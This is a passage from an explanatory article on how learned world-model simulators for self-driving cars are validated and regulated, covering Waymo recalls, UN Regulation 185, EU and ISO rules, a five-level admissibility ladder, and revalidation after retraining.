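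Newer models have also improved at forecasting cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared AI models with a leading physics-based system. One AI model, FGN, predicted the paths of about 90% of the 41 storms they scored from 2025 more accurately than the physics-based system did. But it still tended to underestimate peak winds, and the physics-based system's wind forecasts were closer. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which also learned from a dedicated database of cyclones and forecasts storm strength better than specialised regional models do.

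These results show that learned models can do well on extreme events when their training data contain comparable ones, even from somewhere else. That gives car companies a good reason to share recordings of close calls across cities, and perhaps with each other. But the results give no reason to trust a world model on a kind of collision that appears in nobody's data.

### Whether the policy or the simulator failed

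When a simulated car hits a pedestrian, engineers have to find out whether the policy would do the same on the road. No general method exists, but a series of checks, each requiring more resources than the last, can settle many cases.

To check whether a simulated collision reflects a real failure, testers can first repeat the run with different random noise. A collision that happens once in 100 repeats may be an artifact of image generation or a rare but real failure. They can then inspect the run for impossible events, such as a pedestrian who appears in the middle of an empty road or brakes that do not slow the car as they should. They can also change the source of the images or run the scene in a simulator built by other people. If the collision disappears, the original images or simulator probably caused it.

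The best way to check a simulated collision is to stage the scene with a real car and a dummy, as the Gemini Robotics Team did with scissors and a laptop. If the real car also hits the dummy, the policy has a fault, whatever errors the simulator may have. If the car stops every time, the error is more likely in the simulator, provided the track matches the scene closely. Sometimes both are at fault. A generated pedestrian with blurred legs is a simulator error, but a policy that fails to brake for one may also fail to brake in heavy rain.

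False alarms take up engineers' time and can make a policy too cautious if developers train on them. But engineers look into them, and real tests can show that they are false. When the simulator misses a failure, it produces an uneventful run that nobody has a reason to examine.

Suppose a policy would really fail in 20 of 1,000 scenes. The simulator shows 30 failures, of which 12 are real and 18 are false alarms. Engineers can stage those 30 scenes on a track and find all 12 real failures. The other 8 are among the 970 scenes that the policy passed in simulation, and staging 30 of those at random gives only about a 22% chance of finding at least one.

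This imbalance can also bias the simulator over time. If engineers investigate only failures, they will correct the errors that produce false failures but not those that produce false passes, so each repair will make the simulator more lenient. A company should therefore also stage a random sample of passed scenes, weighted towards those in which the car stopped with little room to spare.

### Failures that appeared on the road

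Waymo's recalls over flooded roads and construction zones show that real driving still reveals failures after very extensive testing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove on.

The filing on the second recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes at least 13 events. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed the Bay Area events to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

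The recalls do not show that a simulator was at fault. Both filings leave the field for the cause blank, and neither mentions simulation. Waymo may never have simulated these situations, or its simulator may have shown the cars handling them safely. Or the simulator may have shown the failures, and engineers may have misjudged how serious or common they were. Only Waymo's internal test records could show which explanation is right.

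The $3/n$ rule assumes independent trials, but twelve of the construction events happened on just two days. The cars all run the same software, so a road closure that it handles badly can cause every car that reaches it to fail. Millions of uneventful miles on other roads are therefore weaker evidence of safety than the rule implies, and so are millions of simulated runs that all model closures in the same wrong way.

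Waymo fixed the construction problem mainly with new software, which it had installed on all the affected cars by 29 June. For floods, it first used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This reduced how often the cars encountered flooded roads, and Waymo could do it without knowing how often they would fail on one.

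## What standards and regulators now require of virtual testing

No federal authority had approved Waymo's driving software before these failures, because US manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Many other countries use type approval, in which a public authority examines a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. New United Nations rules for automated cars cover both systems and make simulation part of the evidence.

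### From test results to an approved car

In type approval, the manufacturer compares its simulator with physical tests, then uses simulated and real results in a safety case. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. A technical service, which is a testing organisation designated by the authority, may examine this material, and the authority decides whether to grant approval. Japan's transport ministry outlines the same sequence, in which the manufacturer explains the vehicle's safety and its own organisation before launch, the authority checks them, and the manufacturer then monitors its cars after launch and reports accidents and faults.

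The authority approves the car and accredits the simulator only indirectly, by accepting a safety case that relies on simulated results. A second manufacturer that buys the same world model for a different car has to make its own safety case.

The assessor can also run confirmatory tests. According to SAE's *Confirmatory testing/approval of manufacturer's scenarios* (2026), a proposal from an engineering association, these tests are meant to verify that the manufacturer's own testing is accurate. For the braking car, an assessor might pick one simulated encounter from the safety case, rebuild it on a track with a dummy, and check that the real car stops where the simulated one did, within the manufacturer's stated error.

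The European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1* (2026) would let assessors run confirmatory tests virtually if the tests stay within the simulator's scope and capability. A virtual repeat can reveal a misreported result or a badly chosen setting. But if the assessor repeats the test in the manufacturer's own world model, an error in that model, such as a pedestrian simulated half a metre out of place, will appear both times.

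A second SAE proposal, *Approval of the manufacturer's test scenarios* (2026), is more useful for learned simulators. It would let the assessor ask for scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and variations of those already there, including some at or beyond the edge of the conditions in which the car may drive itself. This helps because the developers cannot have tuned a world model on scenes the assessor had not yet chosen. However, under the proposal the variations should be compatible with the simulator's limitations, so a manufacturer could keep the hardest scenes out of the virtual tests by declaring a narrow scope. In that case, the assessor should ask for physical evidence about those scenes.

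### Independent and competent assessors

NASA funds its technical authority separately so that a project cannot put pressure on it. The European Union's general rules on virtual testing, in *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), are looser. They require a physical test to prove that the mathematical model gives comparable results, but they let either the manufacturer or the technical service write the validation report.

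An assessor has more reason to insist on independent tests when the simulator is a world model, because there are no equations to review. In one good arrangement, the manufacturer would freeze the simulator, the assessor would choose 30 scenes at random from the declared scope, and the manufacturer would hand over the simulator's predictions before anyone drives the real car. If the simulator's error is too large in 10% of scenes, 30 tests have a 96% chance of including at least one such scene. If it is too large in only 1%, the chance is 26%. A test of this size can expose a poor simulator but can't establish that a good one is reliable in rare cases.

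Independence is also of little use if the assessor lacks the skills. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the US, doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to assess automated driving in the full range of complex situations. It has an interest in saying so, but regulators have a similar worry. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the negotiations, reports in *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) on a May workshop about extending virtual testing to other vehicle rules. The participants still had to agree on audit skills, uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility. A later summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, still lists the qualifications of authorities and technical services as an open issue.

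The assessor also needs access to information, such as records of the training data, that a manufacturer may not have if it bought its world model. A British paper on approving driving systems from outside suppliers, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists withheld information as one of the difficulties. The same difficulty would arise with a bought simulator.

### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

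On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in which governments negotiate vehicle rules, voted for two texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT, calls them the first globally harmonised framework for automated driving. There are two texts because they fall under separate treaties. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's type approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the US. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement starts its own national process and may adopt all or part of a global regulation, or give notice of why it cannot.

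Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object by 30 January 2027. The working papers GlobalAutoRegs had listed by early November mention no objections and already cover how to apply the regulation. Japan's transport ministry expects it to take effect around January.

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to session reports collected in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

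The provisions on simulation follow the same approach. They apply to the whole toolchain, meaning the simulator together with the programs that feed it and process its results. Elliot London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, describes the draft of the global regulation in some detail. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators. Under the draft, a manufacturer must:

- describe the scope of its toolchains, their limitations and assumptions, and the sources of uncertainty;
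- document estimates of the numerical error;
- review the results of validation tests and explain any differences between simulated and real results;
- leave a traceable chain of evidence from each simulation to the safety claim it supports.

The provisions set no required level of realism, but the quality of the simulation must be in proportion to the risk, as in the NASA and ASME standards. Shortly before the vote, UNECE's *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) put forward a separate paragraph requiring manufacturers to document each toolchain's scope and identify its limitations. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the provisions also extend, in some cases, to the qualifications of individual staff.

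### Applying the provisions to a world model

A manufacturer that uses a video world model could state the model's scope fairly easily, but listing all the model's limitations is harder, as it also is under NASA's standard.

An estimate of numerical error means little for a network that does not solve equations. If the manufacturer reports how much the stopping distance changes with the random noise or the number of passes, it should state that neither figure is a bound on the error. An authority that accepted these figures as "numerical error" would have no more reason to trust the simulator, even though the file would be complete.

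The duty to explain differences may be the most demanding. A single network has no separate parts to test, so the team can often say when an error occurs, for example mainly at dusk, but not why. London expects the documents to let an authority trace, after an accident, where and how an error arose. For a learned simulator, the documents could identify the version and its training data, but perhaps not the reason for a particular mistake.

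The Alliance supported adopting the global regulation but called its simulation provisions "extremely prescriptive", citing staff qualifications as an example. It also said the provisions give no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation.

The first objection is weak where it concerns staff. The engineer who ran Crater for Columbia had used it only twice before, so a safety authority has good reason to ask how experienced the staff are. The second objection is stronger. London suggests that the regulation avoids an accuracy threshold because accuracy depends heavily on how people configure a simulator, and says that an industry group, ASAM Quantifying Simulation Quality, is working on common measures. A single threshold for every use would make little sense, but the manufacturer and the authority should agree on an error limit for each use before the validation tests. If they wait for the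 results, they will be tempted to accept whatever error the simulator has.

Neither London's account nor UNECE's summaries of the two texts mention special provisions for learned or generative simulators. London does write that a simulation provider must show that its models rest on "proper physics", but London's company sells physics-based simulation and would benefit from such a requirement. The requirements London lists do not demand equations, so they do not exclude learned simulators, but anyone using one has to work out what several of the requirements mean for it.

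So far, the negotiators have mostly been concerned with AI in the car. A Japanese paper from October, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, proposes how to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does the entire driving task. It lists three problems with these systems: limited insight into their decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding the cause of an accident. All three also arise when one network does the entire simulation.

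A group that will revise both regulations will first meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its draft amendments are due by January 2029. The European Commission has prepared an outlook on the credibility and testing provisions. Guidance could come sooner than the amendments, since the World Forum may adopt a document in March 2027 explaining how to apply the two regulations and what evidence to provide, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The wording will matter beyond automated cars, because most participants in the May workshop wanted to base virtual testing in other UN rules on the same provisions.

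### Europe, China and the United States

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets binding EU rules for the type approval of fully automated vehicles, including criteria for judging a manufacturer's virtual toolchain. The criteria cover what the toolchain can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what skill it takes to use, and whether it suits its purpose. The manufacturer must also document its validation data and how it fitted the models' parameters to data. Read literally, this requirement covers a world model's entire training process, including the training of the general video model it is built on.

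The European Commission wrote these rules in August 2022, before GAIA-1, an early generative world model for driving, appeared in 2023. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended them and took effect on 24 March. Its changes include a new diagram of distances during turns and crossings, a revised point on the manufacturer's organisation and an additional annex.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has published an interpretation of the regulation, whose appendix gives technical guidance on assessing a virtual toolchain's credibility. Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, added a volume on testing for type approval and on the operational design domain, the conditions in which a manufacturer says its system can drive. The appendix would be a good place for advice on learned simulators, since the JRC can revise its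 guidance without changing the law.

China has prepared a mandatory national standard. According to the session reports, its delegate told the other negotiators in January that the standard builds on the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions. A world model that satisfies Regulation 185 might therefore need further evidence in China.

In the US, NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated driving, which manufacturers are not required to follow. It opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 that runs for at least a year. One proposed chapter is on verification and validation with advanced testing methods, and it could cover world models.

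### ISO's scheme for qualifying a test environment

Regulation 185 requires manufacturers to show that their toolchains are credible but does not prescribe a method. In October 2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published one, ISO/PAS 34506, as a publicly available specification (PAS), which it can issue faster than a full standard. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that the specification qualifies a virtual test environment at three levels: the environment's performance, how it is developed and how people use it. The specification can support an application under Regulation 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements.

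Each of these could fail separately. Suppose a world model predicts stopping distances well on dry roads, so its performance is good. If nobody recorded which videos the model was trained on, the development process is poor, and the good results may come from testing it on scenes it had already seen. If an engineer uses the model for icy roads, the usage is at fault, even if the developers did their work well.

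The published scope keeps the main exclusion from the draft. The document does not apply to "the validation or assessment of individual simulation models", such as models of sensors or vehicle dynamics, or to the evaluation of the driving system's performance (ISO, 2026). It covers both open-loop and closed-loop testing. The scope does not mention learned or generative simulators.

A company could therefore qualify the whole environment of a hybrid such as OmniDreams under ISO's scheme, but it would need another method for the image network. The five older frameworks that Barbedienne and colleagues reviewed assess one model at a time, so they don't cover the whole environment. A company might combine the two approaches, but someone would still have to work out how errors in the image network affect the whole environment.

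The exclusion is harder to interpret for a fully generative simulator, in which the test environment and the individual model are the same network. The sensible reading is that the network is in scope when a company uses it as a test environment for cars. Otherwise a company could avoid the scheme by merging all of its simulator's components into one model. ISO should settle this in the next edition.

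The developer Wayve contributed to the document. Daniel Quirke, who leads its policy work on automated vehicles, told Highways News that the company hopes to see the document develop "to cover the latest advances in simulation methods". Wayve develops world models, so it would benefit from a recognised route to their acceptance, but an authority that has to judge such a model would benefit too.

### The admissibility ladder

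Oefinger and colleagues have proposed the kind of criteria that these texts lack. They found that the most recent standards-body publication on driving simulation, a 2024 IEEE white paper, mentions world models as an emerging technology but sets no conditions for accepting their results. Their proposal takes two ideas from older practice: a simulator needs only enough fidelity for its intended use, and its users must declare the limits within which it works.

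They arrange the evidence in five levels, and a simulator reaches a level only if it also satisfies all the lower ones.

| Level | What a user may claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The video looks plausible | Visual scores such as Fréchet video distance |
| L1, action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different videos | Tests of whether the simulated car follows commands |
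| L2, envelope-declared | Results are valid within stated conditions and a stated run length | Checks against real physical behaviour, a limit on drift, and software that refuses unfamiliar inputs |
| L3, failure-attributable | Engineers can tell the simulator's failures from the policy's | Known signs of failure outside the stated conditions, and a procedure for separating the two causes |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Good results in simulation predict good results in reality | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

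Results count as evidence of safety only at L4, and only within the conditions declared at L2. L1 is the most valuable addition to existing practice. Hand-built simulators rarely fail to respond to braking, so older standards had little reason to require a test for it.

Much of the ladder is still untested. In their trial with Vista and Epona, Oefinger and colleagues measured L0, L1 and one part of L2, which is how long the simulated car stays near its commanded path. They did not compare the simulators' reactions with measured physical behaviour, try to detect unfamiliar inputs, or attempt L3 or L4. L3 needs data on real failures, which are scarce and differ between kinds of machine. Oefinger and colleagues also leave open whether the five levels are sufficient together, whether they overlap and whether they are in the right order.

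L1 is very easy to pass. A model passes if it performs the commanded manoeuvre significantly more often than chance, which is one time in eight. With the 400 clips in the trial, 64 correct manoeuvres (16%) would be enough. Vista passed with 33% correct. A company that tests emergency braking needs a limit on the error in the car's motion instead.

L4 has the opposite problem, because its claim is stronger than its evidence can support. It requires only a correlation, with no minimum value and no minimum number of policies. As the four braking policies showed, the correlation can be perfect even when every score is 20 percentage points too high. To support a claim of safety, L4 should also require a limit on the difference between simulated and real results, and an estimate of how often a policy passes in simulation in scenes where it would fail in reality.

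The strict order of the levels is also questionable. RoboWorld's scores agreed closely with a leaderboard of real robot tests, which is the kind of evidence L4 calls for. But its developers ran policies in pictures of spacecraft and mine tunnels, where L2 would require a refusal, so on that evidence it could not rank above L1. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) sorts outcome evidence into its own four levels and treats them as complementary, so success at one does not imply success at another. A manufacturer would do better to use Oefinger and colleagues' levels as a checklist and report the evidence for each. Oefinger and colleagues propose something similar. They call the levels a vocabulary for discussion, not a mandatory standard, and suggest that developers state which levels a simulator meets and on what evidence.

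### When the simulator is retrained

All this evidence concerns one version of a simulator, but developers retrain world models often. When an engineer corrects the tyre equation in a hand-built simulator, the code for pedestrians stays the same, and the engineer can work out which tests to repeat. Retraining a network can change any of its parameters, so a team that adds night-time videos may also change how the simulated car brakes at noon. The team should therefore treat the retrained network as a new simulator.

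*Regulation (EU) 2018/858* requires the manufacturer to tell the authority about any change to the model or its software that is "likely to invalidate the validation report", and the authority may then require a new validation. This works well if an engineer can predict what a change will do. Nobody can do that reliably for a retrained network, so the manufacturer should assume that the old report no longer holds until new tests show otherwise.

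A company can reuse its real-world recordings when it repeats the comparison for a retrained simulator. If it has recorded 200 braking runs on a track, for example, it can generate the same 200 runs in the new simulator, using the policy version that drove the real car, with no new track time. The recordings must stay out of the training data, and they become less useful as a test if the company uses them to choose among many versions of the simulator. It should hold back some recordings for a final check and add new ones over time.

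The company can also compare the new simulator with the old one. For any run, if $S_{\text{new}}$ and $S_{\text{old}}$ are the two simulated stopping distances and $D$ is the real one, then

$$|S_{\text{new}} - D| \le |S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}}| + |S_{\text{old}} - D|.$$

Suppose the old simulator was within 1.2 metres of reality in 95% of scenes, and the new one is within 0.3 metres of the old one in 95% of the same kind of scenes. The new simulator is then within 1.5 metres of reality in at least 90% of those scenes. Comparing the two versions needs only computing time, so the company can do it on tens of thousands of scenes and reserve track tests for the scenes where the versions differ most. The comparison does not show which version is right, and it cannot detect errors that both share.

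How much to repeat depends on what changed. A reasonable scheme would be:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New chip or software, same network | Generate the same scenes from the same noise and compare the results |
| Further training on new recordings | All comparisons with real runs and all tests of action-following, plus new track runs in the conditions the training was meant to improve |
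| A different general video model underneath | The whole assessment, including the origin of the training data |
| A new policy in an unchanged simulator | New pairs of simulated and real runs with that policy |

The third case will be common. Waymo built its world model on Genie 3, and Google DeepMind has since introduced Genie 4. If Waymo switched to Genie 4, its simulator might well improve, but the old validation results would not show by how much, or whether some scenes had got worse.

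Some regulators would rather approve a company's process for updating its models than each update. In October, according to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" for vehicles. Authorities would check how a company handles data, development, testing, changes and monitoring, without reapproving the model after every update. The proposal covers AI in vehicles, but an authority could treat simulators the same way, and may have to if they are retrained often.

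For a simulator, such a process should include fixed limits on error and a duty to withdraw any version that exceeds them. The company should also have to show that the process works. *Towards Safe World Models* counts evidence as "operational" only if somebody has evaluated the monitoring, maintenance or updating, because that level concerns whether safety lasts. An assessor could test the process by having the company retrain its simulator on deliberately flawed data, such as videos in which cars brake 10% too well, and seeing whether the company's own checks reject the retrained simulator.
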